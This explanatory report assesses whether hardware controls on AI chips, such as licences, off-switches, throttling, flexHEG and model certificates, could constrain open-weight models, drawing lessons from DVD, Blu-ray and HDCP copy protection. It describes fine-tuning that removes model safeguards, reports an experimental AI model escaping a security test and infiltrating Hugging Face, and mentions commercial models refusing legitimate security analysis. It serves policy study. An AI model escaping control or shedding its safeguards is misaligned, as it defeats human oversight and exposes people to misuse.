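# Can hardware controls constrain AI model weights that are already public? Lessons from DRM and trusted computing

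## What would a hardware control on public weights have to do?

A hardware control on AI is a mechanism in a chip, or in the firmware that starts it, that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. Policy researchers also call this on-chip governance. The chips are accelerators, usually GPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Some proposals concern export rules, or ways for states to check each other's promises about training. Others are aimed at people who run AI models that are already public. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting distribution does little once people can reconfigure a model and run it where nobody is watching, so the place to intervene shifts from the software to the computers that run it. What a chip would have to do depends on what weights are and what happens to them after release.

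### Weights and their release

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They determine which output, such as an answer, the model produces from a given input, such as a question, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. During training, the developer runs the model through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights along the way. The result is a file that can be very large but can be copied like any other.

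OpenAI and Anthropic keep that file private for their strongest models. Users send in text and get text back, and the company can monitor the traffic, close abusive accounts and quickly change the safeguards. Other developers, many of them Chinese, post the file publicly for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People often call these models "open source". Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls that an imprecise shorthand, because the developers don't usually release the training data or code. A researcher who wants to know how someone made the model needs those missing parts, but a person can run it without them.

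Some open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to a model OpenAI released in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

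A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Z.ai helped to write. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

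Taking the file down helps a little. The UK institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads slows the spread, and that a developer can make a hazardous model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. But anyone with a copy can pass it on, and some releases never depended on a central site. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in charge of distribution. A developer last has real control just before release. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced a two-week delay to the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so capable at exploiting security flaws.

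Running a model to get outputs, called inference, takes the weights, some freely available software and a machine with enough memory. NTIA notes that users can run models on their own machines or rent one from a cloud company. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, a model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes and a model with a trillion weights fills 2,000. Users can round each weight to fewer bits, called quantization, which reduces quality somewhat. At 4 bits, the same two models need about 4 and 500 gigabytes. The smaller one then fits on an ordinary laptop, and Gomes names two programs, Ollama and LM Studio, that let people run such models at home. The larger one needs several data-centre accelerators or a very well-equipped workstation. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the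 largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, who can pay for the computing and have the expertise to use it.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. People use it to teach a model a regional language or a specialised job. It can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have looked for ways to make those refusals survive tampering. But the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such protections. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this takes minutes. Content filters shipped with the model are even weaker, since the user can switch them off. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically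 to disable their safeguards.

In work by the UK institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, leaving harmful material out of the training data was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than adding defences after training. Developers have to do this before training the model, so it can't help with weights that are already public.

### The parts that hardware controls use

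Anyone designing a control on the chip would start from a handful of older ideas in computer security.

Every check that a computer performs depends on the component doing the checking, which may also be compromised. The checks therefore need a root of trust, which the *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a starting point that is implicitly trusted. Ordinary software makes a poor root because a flaw in any layer beneath it can undo the protection, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page. In practice the root is usually a small piece of circuitry and read-only code, together with a cryptographic key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip.

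Secure boot extends that trust from the root to the operating system. When the machine starts, the root checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and launches it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next one in the same way.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine and from the person who operates it. A hospital that rents a cloud server might want one to keep patient records from the cloud company. A film studio might want much the same technology in a customer's television, to protect its films from the customer who paid for the television.

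In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and someone elsewhere can check it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the body that sets internet standards, separates the device that produces the evidence from the verifier that appraises it and the "relying party" that acts on the result. In one of its examples, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine whose state it cannot confirm. A device can truthfully attest that it is running forbidden software, and this has no consequence unless the relying party withholds something the user wants.

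Owners can also attack the hardware itself. One form of protection is tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the example of mountings that make it obvious if someone has taken components apart and put them back. This is useful where an inspector will check the hardware, but nearly useless in a private house.

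Tamper-proof hardware aims to prevent the interference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one design, in which an enclosure around the AI chip detects any attempt at tampering and wipes the chip's secrets, including the private key it would use to sign its statements. Without that key, the chip can no longer authenticate itself, but it can presumably still do calculations. The design therefore has a harsher option, which is to disable the chip permanently by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Only that option would affect someone running public weights at home. The design is hard to build partly because AI chips run much hotter than conventional computing hardware, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without opening a way in.

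### Secret content, locked devices and proof to a remote party

Engineers have combined these parts into controls that keep content secret, make a device run only approved software, or make a device prove its state to someone who can refuse it a service. Each approach depends on a condition that may no longer hold once weights are public.

Digital rights management (DRM) is the familiar example of a control that relies on keeping content secret. A film company sells the film in encrypted form and puts the key inside the player, where the customer can use it but cannot read it. The customer is also the adversary, so the protection fails if the key or the decrypted film gets out of the player. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same arrangement for AI, in which a manufacturer sells devices with a model inside and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, possibly including the customer.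 A protected environment in the device attests to the manufacturer's server, and if the result is good, the server releases either the model or its decryption key.

This scheme is sensible for a model that is still secret, but it has no purpose for published weights, because the key would unlock something the customer can download elsewhere. When a film leaks, its DRM has failed for everyone who finds the copy. Published weights are in that position from the start because the developer chose to release them. A player can also reject any disc that lacks an authorised mark, but that control relies on the lock in the player rather than the secrecy of the film.

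A locked device runs only software that its manufacturer or another authority has approved. Game consoles and many phones work this way, using secure boot. Of the three approaches, only this one still works in principle after the content is public, because the device won't run unapproved content even if anyone can get a copy. Applied to AI, it would mean a model allowlist, with chips that run only the models on an approved list.

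A hardware control on public weights would have to distinguish approved models from unapproved ones, even though both are large tables of numbers and a few minutes of fine-tuning will change those numbers. Counting operations would be easier than recognising a model, but it would miss the changes that strip out safeguards. Those changes take so little computing that, as Gomes observes of European rules, they fall below any threshold for a significant modification. The control would also have to withstand an owner who can spend months working on the chip undisturbed.

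Unlocked chips also have to be scarce. A console game needs that console, whereas weights will run on almost any processor with enough memory, including all the accelerators people bought before anyone added a lock. Gomes accepts that these will keep working for years, but argues that a control need only cover new chips because the uncontrolled share will then shrink. That seems a fair answer for training the next frontier model, which takes new chips in bulk, but it is much weaker for a model that someone has already downloaded and can run.

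Attestation depends on a relying party that can withhold something the user wants. In most of the cases that Birkholz and colleagues collect, this is something reached over a network, such as a bank transaction, a health record or admission to a company network. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own accelerator needs none of these. They have no account to suspend and can run the model offline. A cloud company, however, can refuse service to users who rent its hardware. It could do that without attestation because it owns the machines, but attestation might let a regulator check that it does.

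Attestation could also constrain local users if someone could refuse to let the chip itself operate. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that forces a machine to restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. They intend it to rescue the owner from malware that blocks updates. The same mechanism could enforce an operating licence, a signed permission that the chip checks for itself and without which it slows down or stops. Because this check happens inside the owner's own machine, it is only as strong as that machine's protection against tampering. For local users, this kind of attestation amounts to a locked device with a timer, and it must meet all the conditions above except the need to recognise a model.

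Locks and attestation still depend on secrets. A lock depends on the signing key of whoever approves the software, and attestation depends on a private key inside every device. Publishing the weights does not reveal these keys, so both approaches remain worth examining, unlike DRM in the strict sense.

### Whom the control has to bind

A lock that stops one person may be a trivial nuisance to another, so it helps to separate four kinds of user.

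The casual user installs a ready-made program, runs whatever it offers and gives up at the first real obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute thinks even removable filters are worth having against unsophisticated users, and almost any hardware control would constrain them too if they had to defeat it alone. Often they don't have to, because, as Tse and colleagues note, a single maliciously fine-tuned version can spread to many people who need none of the skill that went into it. A modified chip is harder to spread than a modified model file, since someone has to alter a physical chip for each new owner. This is one of the few advantages hardware starts with.

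A skilled individual or criminal group can fine-tune a model, follow published security research and buy second-hand equipment. Limited by money and scale, they can easily run small and medium-sized models but may have to rent machines for the largest, in which case a cloud company could impose controls on them.

A company has more engineers and far more chips, but it also has a registered address, auditors and a supplier whose support it needs, so it would usually lose more than it gained by getting round a control. It may still have good reasons to want an unrestricted model. Hall recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A control that stopped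 criminals from running such a model might also have stopped Hugging Face.

A state can pay for laboratory attacks on a chip, and some states can design their own chips or order a domestic manufacturer to leave the control out. Gomes reports that the designers of the fuse-blowing enclosure want it to withstand even state-level adversaries, but concede that early versions may have to trade off some security against the sophistication of the rules they can enforce. A state is also the only user on this list that might ask for the control, if its rivals accepted the same one.

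## Which hardware controls have been proposed, and which would touch public weights?

Most people who design hardware controls for AI have had states and large companies in mind, and they treat a person running a downloaded model on their own machine mainly as an exception. Some of these designs would affect that person anyway, depending on whether the control acts on the whole chip, the computation the chip is doing, or the particular model loaded into it.

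### Controls on the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes operating licences for data-centre AI chips. Each chip would carry a hardened security module that checks whether its firmware is up to date and whether it holds a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

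Researchers at RAND, another think tank, proposed much the same thing in the same month under the name "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how it would work. A meter on the chip measures use, for example in operations or clock cycles. The authority signs a licence that permits a set amount of use, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot change. When the amount runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads another licence. Each licence names one chip and carries a higher number than the last, so an owner can't copy it to other chips or use it twice. Intel already sells server processors with some features locked until the customer buys a licence for them.

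The licence has to be a permission that expires, rather than an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such an order. An expiring licence also works offline, since someone can carry the next one to the machine on a storage device.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that RAND's proposed chips would drop to 1% of their computing performance when the licence expired. If everything slowed down by that much, an answer that took ten seconds would take about seventeen minutes. This would stop most people from running a public model on the chip, but also from using it for anything else. The licence applies to the chip and its owner, so someone with a valid one could run an altered model as easily as the original.

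That limits how useful licences would be for gaming cards, which many people use to run models at home. The authority would be licensing millions of people it knew nothing about, with no particular reason to refuse most of them. CNAS instead proposes licences for data-centre chips, and considers "some limited mechanisms" for consumer GPUs only if these become subject to export controls.

A single security module also gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data.

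When the chip powers on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block's circuit stops working and the chip's results become useless. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. In the main design the blocks hold only a public key, so they contain no secret worth stealing.

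The blocks would take up little room. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add the protections against physical attack that smartcards and payment terminals have. But even if each block were ten times as large, the overhead would be 5%, which is significant but probably not prohibitive.

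Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, for example by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. The details of the design also suit data centres more than personal computers. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so someone who switched off their computer every night would need new licences every morning.

A licensing scheme could slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre accelerator, and restricted parts of its memory system while it did calculations typical of language models. Cutting one shared cache to an eighth of its capacity reduced prompt-processing speed by 80%. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond reduced the speed of generating the answer by about as much. The mechanism needs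 negligible extra circuitry and takes effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

Ma and Forzani worry mostly about an AI agent that has escaped control, and assume that nobody can alter the chip itself. They leave it to others to decide when to slow the agent down. They suggest that a signed message from an outside authority could be one trigger, but acknowledge that someone might try to block it. They took their calculations from three open-weight models, so the throttle would clearly work on public weights. However, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the size or order of the calculations, so the throttle would slow a model by the same amount whether or not anyone had removed its safeguards.

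### Controls on the computation

A control could also count the calculations a chip performs and permit only some of them. Researchers measure AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A meter could count these directly or track a related quantity, such as energy use, clock cycles or data moved to and from memory. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for many of these. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for governance because Nvidia designed them for debugging and people can access them through the firmware.

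A chip that meters its computation can also limit it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that halt after a set number of FLOP, as part of a "pause button" for training dangerously powerful models.

Limits meant for training would rarely affect someone who only runs a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per weight to produce one token, or word fragment. At 50 tokens a second, a model with 8 billion weights does about 800 billion operations per second and would take roughly 400,000 years to reach the EU's threshold. Regulators could set a much lower limit, but Ansari cites work by Puri finding that a threshold low enough to block attacks with miniature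 AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business use.

Some proposals limit the connections between chips instead, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In RAND's "fixed set" proposal, a chip could communicate at high speed only with a preauthorised group. Such a limit would not affect someone whose model fits on one machine. It also looks less promising for training than it did, because research from Google DeepMind, cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues, cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of about a hundred.

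The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places the AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.

The guarantee processor can produce signed receipts for the work the chip has done. Suppose that three devices contribute to an intermediate result during training. Their receipts add up to a total, which is passed to the next device along with the result. This continues until the finished model has a single total. The developer can then prove to a regulator that training took less than a certain number of FLOP, without giving the exact figure or revealing anything else about the model.

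The processor can also enforce rules that might cap the size of a training run, require safety tests during it, or allow a model to run only with certain safeguards. Depending on how the manufacturer configures the device, the owner, a government or a large group of governments could set these rules. To make sure that owners install new rules, the processor could block the chip unless they updated the firmware about every three months.

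One part of the design, a proposed baseline of permitted uses, comes close to a control on public weights. It would survive even if a chip's licence lapsed, so that the licence issuer could not block everything. Authorities could sign specific tasks as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, and every chip would always allow them. If they signed most popular models, the majority of chips used for inference might need no licence, and only people who wanted to do something else would have to apply. This is in effect an allowlist of models, and a public model stripped of its safeguards would not be on it.

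But the same baseline might also leave small clusters of chips unrestricted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls restrictions on small-scale computation "practically always largely futile", because bad actors can nearly always find a modest amount of uncontrolled computing power. The effect on public models would depend heavily on what counts as small. A trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators, so an exemption for a single server would probably cover most public models.

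The flexHEG report raises two further problems with approving models. An approval that nobody can withdraw is risky, because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. The chip also cannot detect what the user intends. For example, searching a program for security flaws involves the same calculations whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Controls on the model

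The most direct proposal is a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, which is explicitly about open-weight models. An authority would assess each model and issue it a certificate, and GPUs would refuse to load any model's weights without a valid one. The post compares this to the certificates that let browsers confirm a secure connection to a website.

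A hardware check on a model works much like a browser's check on a website, but the users' incentives differ. Someone visiting their bank's website wants the browser to reject an impostor, whereas someone trying to run a model without safeguards wants to get past the check and owns the machine that performs it.

Ideally, a certificate would confirm that a model is safe, but the post concedes that nobody knows how to establish this. It suggests instead certifying only the original models, on the assumption that developers generally release them with decent safeguards, and refusing to certify altered versions. That would shut out researchers and hobbyists who fine-tune models for harmless reasons, so the post considers applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those that reach ASL-3, one of the levels the AI company Anthropic uses to grade its safety precautions.

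This exemption seems hard to operate, because a hobbyist's weak model and a powerful model with its safeguards removed would both arrive at the chip without a certificate. The chip would need some other way to distinguish the powerful one. It might use the number of weights, but it is far from obvious that a chip can detect anything more about a model.

The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, because new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions. One commenter preferred building it into the chip, as Apple does to prevent its devices from running software it hasn't signed. The post's writer has made a proof of concept using a protected environment on AMD processors, but sees the economics as a bigger obstacle than the engineering. It isn't clear why Nvidia would agree to restrict what customers can do with a very expensive product.

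A scheme called Verified Open Weights would also have the chip check the model, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It is meant to prevent companies and governments from developing powerful models in secret. The chip would compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and would run the model only if those weights are openly published. Further training would need approval from several parties, perhaps three.

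This scheme would allow a version of a model without safeguards as long as someone had published it, and people already share such versions. It would stop people from altering a model in private, unfortunately including a hospital that had fine-tuned one on patient records and could hardly publish the result.

### Gomes's case for controlled hardware and open weights

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants hardware controls so that developers can keep releasing weights. Most countries can't train a frontier model. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs in those regions. For countries that can't train their own, open-weight models are one of the main ways to get AI they can adapt and run themselves. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, he argues, people will turn to smuggled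 chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, and there will be less oversight than before.

He proposes three rules to start with. Any training run above a certain size must produce a signed record of the computing and chips it used. The most capable models must be bound to particular attested installations to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips must confirm their compliance at regular intervals, or lose some of their capabilities until they do.

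Gomes says these rules don't restrict what people train or how they deploy it. They create a reliable record, and governments could add stricter rules once they trusted the system. That is a reasonable start, but the rules achieve very little for weights that are already public. The fine-tuning that removes safeguards is far too small for the logging rule to catch. Binding a model to particular installations makes sense if one company holds the only copy, but it's hard to see what it would mean for a model that people have downloaded millions of times.

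The tools for binding models are also at an early stage. Keyfort, one tool that Gomes cites, can move a protected program between machines with 0.7 seconds of downtime if the program has no more than 16 kilobytes of data. A model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits per weight, is a million times larger than that limit.

The check-in rule would reach someone running a model at home if their chip were new enough. But they could check in every time and still run whatever they wanted, because no rule forbids it. Gomes's separate list of threats and responses includes a cap on the computing power available to workloads that the hardware has not attested. This stricter measure could affect local users directly, but he leaves it out of the starting rules and warns that asking for too much would push people towards uncontrolled hardware.

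### Readiness and intended targets

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor how people use chips, six verify what they claim and seven enforce rules. The paper rates how ready each one is. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working prototypes or products, and engineers could build a "near-term" one without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to a working prototype. Different versions of some mechanisms get different ratings.

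Most of the deployable mechanisms are outside the chip. They include cloud companies' billing records and ability to turn customers away, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work in a data centre, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on people who are hiding what they do. Chip registries and a basic form of location checking are near-term. On-chip metering, flexHEG, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences all require R&D, and limits on networking built into the chip are speculative. Nearly all the controls that would have to work inside a machine against its owner's wishes therefore either require R&D or are speculative.

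Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about licences, which they think manufacturers could add to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. But they rate that version's tamper resistance as low, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. That version might be enough for a company that doesn't want to be caught breaking the rules, but constraining someone at home who has no inspectors to worry about would take the harder, more tamper-resistant version.

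Ansari writes that the most important mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years of R&D, and then 4 more years to reach enough chips. These figures come from the CNAS report, so the two sources provide only one estimate. If the leading chip companies started at the beginning of 2027, controlled chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Developers would have published many more generations of open-weight models by then.

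Ansari also observes that most of the 20 mechanisms are for training, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. The focus on training is largely deliberate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that it is easier and better to focus on the handful of developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on frontier models than on the many startups and academics who also use AI chips. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would affect almost no one else. In the flexHEG report, hardware controls would likewise govern only the most compute-intensive AI, and intelligence agencies would handle small-scale malicious use.

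Someone with one computer and a downloaded model would also gain nothing from two incentives proposed for adopting hardware controls. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, who also worked on flexHEG, presents the technology as a way for data centres to prove that nobody has tampered with their customers' workloads, and for countries to export chips more freely. In December 2024, CNAS recommended that the US government exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

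Few of the proposals therefore deal with public weights. Gomes's rules would mostly provide for monitoring, and Verified Open Weights would accept any published model. Only the certificates, and perhaps flexHEG's list of approved tasks, would stop a person from running a public model because of how it had been altered.

In the table, readiness follows Ansari's ratings where there is one, and "local use" means running public weights on one's own machine.

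| Proposal | What it acts on | Readiness | Would it reach local use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licences | The chip | Firmware version possible within about a year; tamper-resistant version requires R&D | Only on chips that have them, and whatever the model; intended for data centres |
| Embedded off-switches | The chip | Requires R&D | As for licences; intended to stop misuse of 10,000 chips or more |
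| Dynamic throttling | The chip's speed | Tested in simulation | Only if something triggers it; slows original and altered models alike |
| Metering and FLOP caps | The amount of computation | Requires R&D, though basic counters exist | Hardly ever, at limits meant for training |
| Fixed sets | Connections between chips | Near-term for limits on data-centre equipment; speculative on the chip | No, if the model fits on one machine |
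| FlexHEG | The computation, under changeable rules | Requires R&D | Possibly, through a list of approved models, but small clusters might be exempt |
| Model certificates | The model | Forum proposal with a proof of concept | Yes, this is the purpose |
| Verified Open Weights | The model | Concept only | Yes, but allows any published version, including those without safeguards |
| Logging, instance binding and check-ins | Large training runs, the most capable models and the chip | Depends on flexHEG or similar hardware | Check-ins only, with no limit on which model runs |

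## What does the record of copy protection show?

Film, music and games companies have for decades sold products designed to resist tampering by their owners, while most chip controls that would have to do the same are only proposals. Rohlf (2024) finds the licensing schemes from CNAS and RAND conceptually very similar to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* puts them in the same category as paywalls and read-only files.

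### The key inside the player

Encryption normally protects a message that both the sender and the recipient want to keep secret. A film company can't rely on its customers to protect its films, and they own the players that hold the keys. Engineers can make a key harder to find by hiding it in convoluted software or in a chip, but the player must contain it to play the film. Even if the key stays hidden, anyone can record the screen with a camera.

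The DVD was the first big test. Film studios encrypted the discs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and licensed keys to the companies that made players. In October 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale, a Norwegian teenager called Jon Lech Johansen published DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. A few hobbyists had developed it in their spare time. The studios couldn't replace CSS without leaving millions of existing players unable to play new discs, so they kept it and went to court. In 2000 a New York judge barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing the program, but a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, notes that the code had spread to websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, but also that DVDs were a far greater commercial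 success than the industry had expected.

Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD arrived in 2006 with a copy-protection system called AACS. Each disc carries data from which an approved player can work out the disc's key. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body can revoke the player by excluding it from the data on later discs. Hobbyists began publishing keys for individual films within a year, and in February 2007 they found one that opened every disc released so far. The licensing body revoked the software players that had exposed the keys, and their owners had to install an update before they could watch new films. It also sent legal notices to websites that had published the key. Users of the news site Digg responded by posting the key so often that the site gave up deleting it. In May 2007 the replacement key leaked about a week before the first discs that used it reached the shops.

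Revocation stopped compromised players from opening later discs, but it didn't affect discs people already owned or copies they had already made. For a later generation of discs, the studios made playback on PCs depend on Intel's trusted execution environment (TEE), which caused other problems.

HDCP, a system developed by Intel, encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a television. Each device has its own keys, all derived from one master key, and here too the licensing body could revoke a single device. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Anyone could now generate keys for any number of new devices, which made revoking them one by one pointless. The leak changed little for film piracy, because people were already copying the discs directly. But the industry moved to an incompatible version for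 4K video, and some customers found that their fairly new equipment couldn't show it. An authority that licensed AI chips would also depend on one secret, the key that signs the licences, though it could at least keep that key out of the chips.

Streaming services are in a stronger position than disc manufacturers because they send nothing until the customer presses play. The server then checks the device and sends it a key for the film. Services commonly reserve their highest resolution for devices that decrypt video inside a TEE. If pirates compromise one kind of device, the service can lower its resolution or stop serving it. Even so, pirate copies of popular series usually appear within hours of release.

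Music has leaked from streaming services too. After the pirate library Anna's Archive copied a large part of Spotify's catalogue, the record labels obtained an emergency court order, and the registry that runs .org addresses suspended the site's domain. In February 2026 the site released about 3 million music files anyway. The labels and Spotify won $322 million in April, two months after the files began circulating.

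### One copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues explain why copy protection keeps failing in the same way. By "darknet" they mean all the ways people pass copies to each other, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks, rather than the hidden websites the word now suggests. They assume that any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. Copy protection can therefore fail even if most customers can't break it, because one expert can extract a film and everyone else can download the result.

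The arithmetic is simple. Suppose *n* people each hold a protected copy, and each has a probability *p* of extracting the content. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*. If their attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one copy escapes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 100,000, the risk is over 99.99%. To keep it below 1% with the same number of customers, the protection would have to reduce *p* to about 1 in 10 million or less.

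The attempts aren't independent, because everyone is trying to break the same protection. If it has no flaw that anyone can find, every copy stays protected, and the formula overstates the chance of a leak. But customers differ enormously in skill, and if just one has a 90% chance of success, the film has at least a 90% chance of leaking. For a popular film, this variation in skill seems likely to matter more than the shared design.

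For published weights, the probability of escape in this calculation is already 1, and no improvement to the lock can reduce it. Biddle and colleagues saw some hope in slowing the spread of copies. They thought that even weak DRM would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, and in 2002, when most people still had dial-up modems, downloading a film took determination. Download times no longer slow the spread much. At 100 megabits per second, the 4-gigabyte version of a small model takes about five minutes to download, and the 500-gigabyte version of a model with a trillion weights takes about 11 hours.

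The record companies could also use the law against file sharing. They shut down Napster, an early music-sharing service, by attacking its central index, and Biddle and colleagues expected further lawsuits against people who shared large collections. Those methods relied on the copying being illegal, whereas the licence on an open-weight model usually permits copying.

The formula is less discouraging for a lock on chips, because an unlocked chip can't be copied like a file. If 100,000 people own locked chips and 1 in 10,000 can unlock theirs, about ten chips end up unlocked. This assumes that each owner has to break the lock from scratch. Biddle and colleagues call a system BOBE-weak (for "break once, break everywhere") if a method that defeats one device also defeats all others of its kind, and BOBE-strong if it doesn't. CSS was their prime example of a BOBE-weak system, and they judged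 that most commercial DRM had the same fault.

Rohlf applies the same test to AI chips. Exploiting a flaw in firmware that every chip shares would take very little effort per chip, since one attack would work on all of them. If attackers instead had to extract a different secret from each chip with special equipment, the total effort would grow with the number of chips. Rohlf thinks a control needs at least this property to be worth having. Attackers could still unlock a few chips, whose owners could run models for other people over the internet.

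### A lock that looks for marked content

Around 2002 some companies and politicians wanted to go further than DRM and have devices block pirated content wherever it came from. Publishers would put an invisible watermark in a song or film, and a player that detected the mark would play the file only with a licence. US Senator Fritz Hollings's bill went part of the way towards making such detectors compulsory. This is probably the closest copy protection has come to a chip that checks models, because it was meant to work on files already in circulation.

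Biddle and colleagues expected watermark detection to fail completely. They knew of no watermark that simple changes to the file couldn't remove. Most schemes put the same secret key in every detector, so one leak would expose it. A software detector would be meaningless because the owner could replace the software, and a hardware detector might become useless within days in a product that customers expected to keep for years. They also argued that a device with a detector is less useful than a competing device without one, so nobody would choose it unless the law left no alternative.

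A model allowlist would avoid two of these problems. The watermark detector let unmarked files through, so pirates only had to remove the mark. A chip with an allowlist would refuse anything without a valid certificate, so removing the certificate would achieve nothing. The chip could also check certificates with a public key, which it wouldn't need to hide. Biddle and colleagues similarly think that tying software to one machine is easier than protecting a film, because the lock only has to resist tampering and doesn't also have to keep a secret. But they add that crackers had broken every deployed system of this kind.

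The commercial objection and the objection about hardware that lasts for years both apply fully to AI chips. The allowlist gets its advantage by blocking everything its authority hasn't approved, which on a film player would have included the customer's own home videos.

### Twelve weeks of protection

Copy protection can be worth paying for even if it eventually fails. The best evidence comes from Denuvo, software that publishers add to PC games to make them harder to tamper with. Crackers, the people who remove such protection, have defeated Denuvo many times, but for years they had to crack each game separately, and some games took much longer than others.

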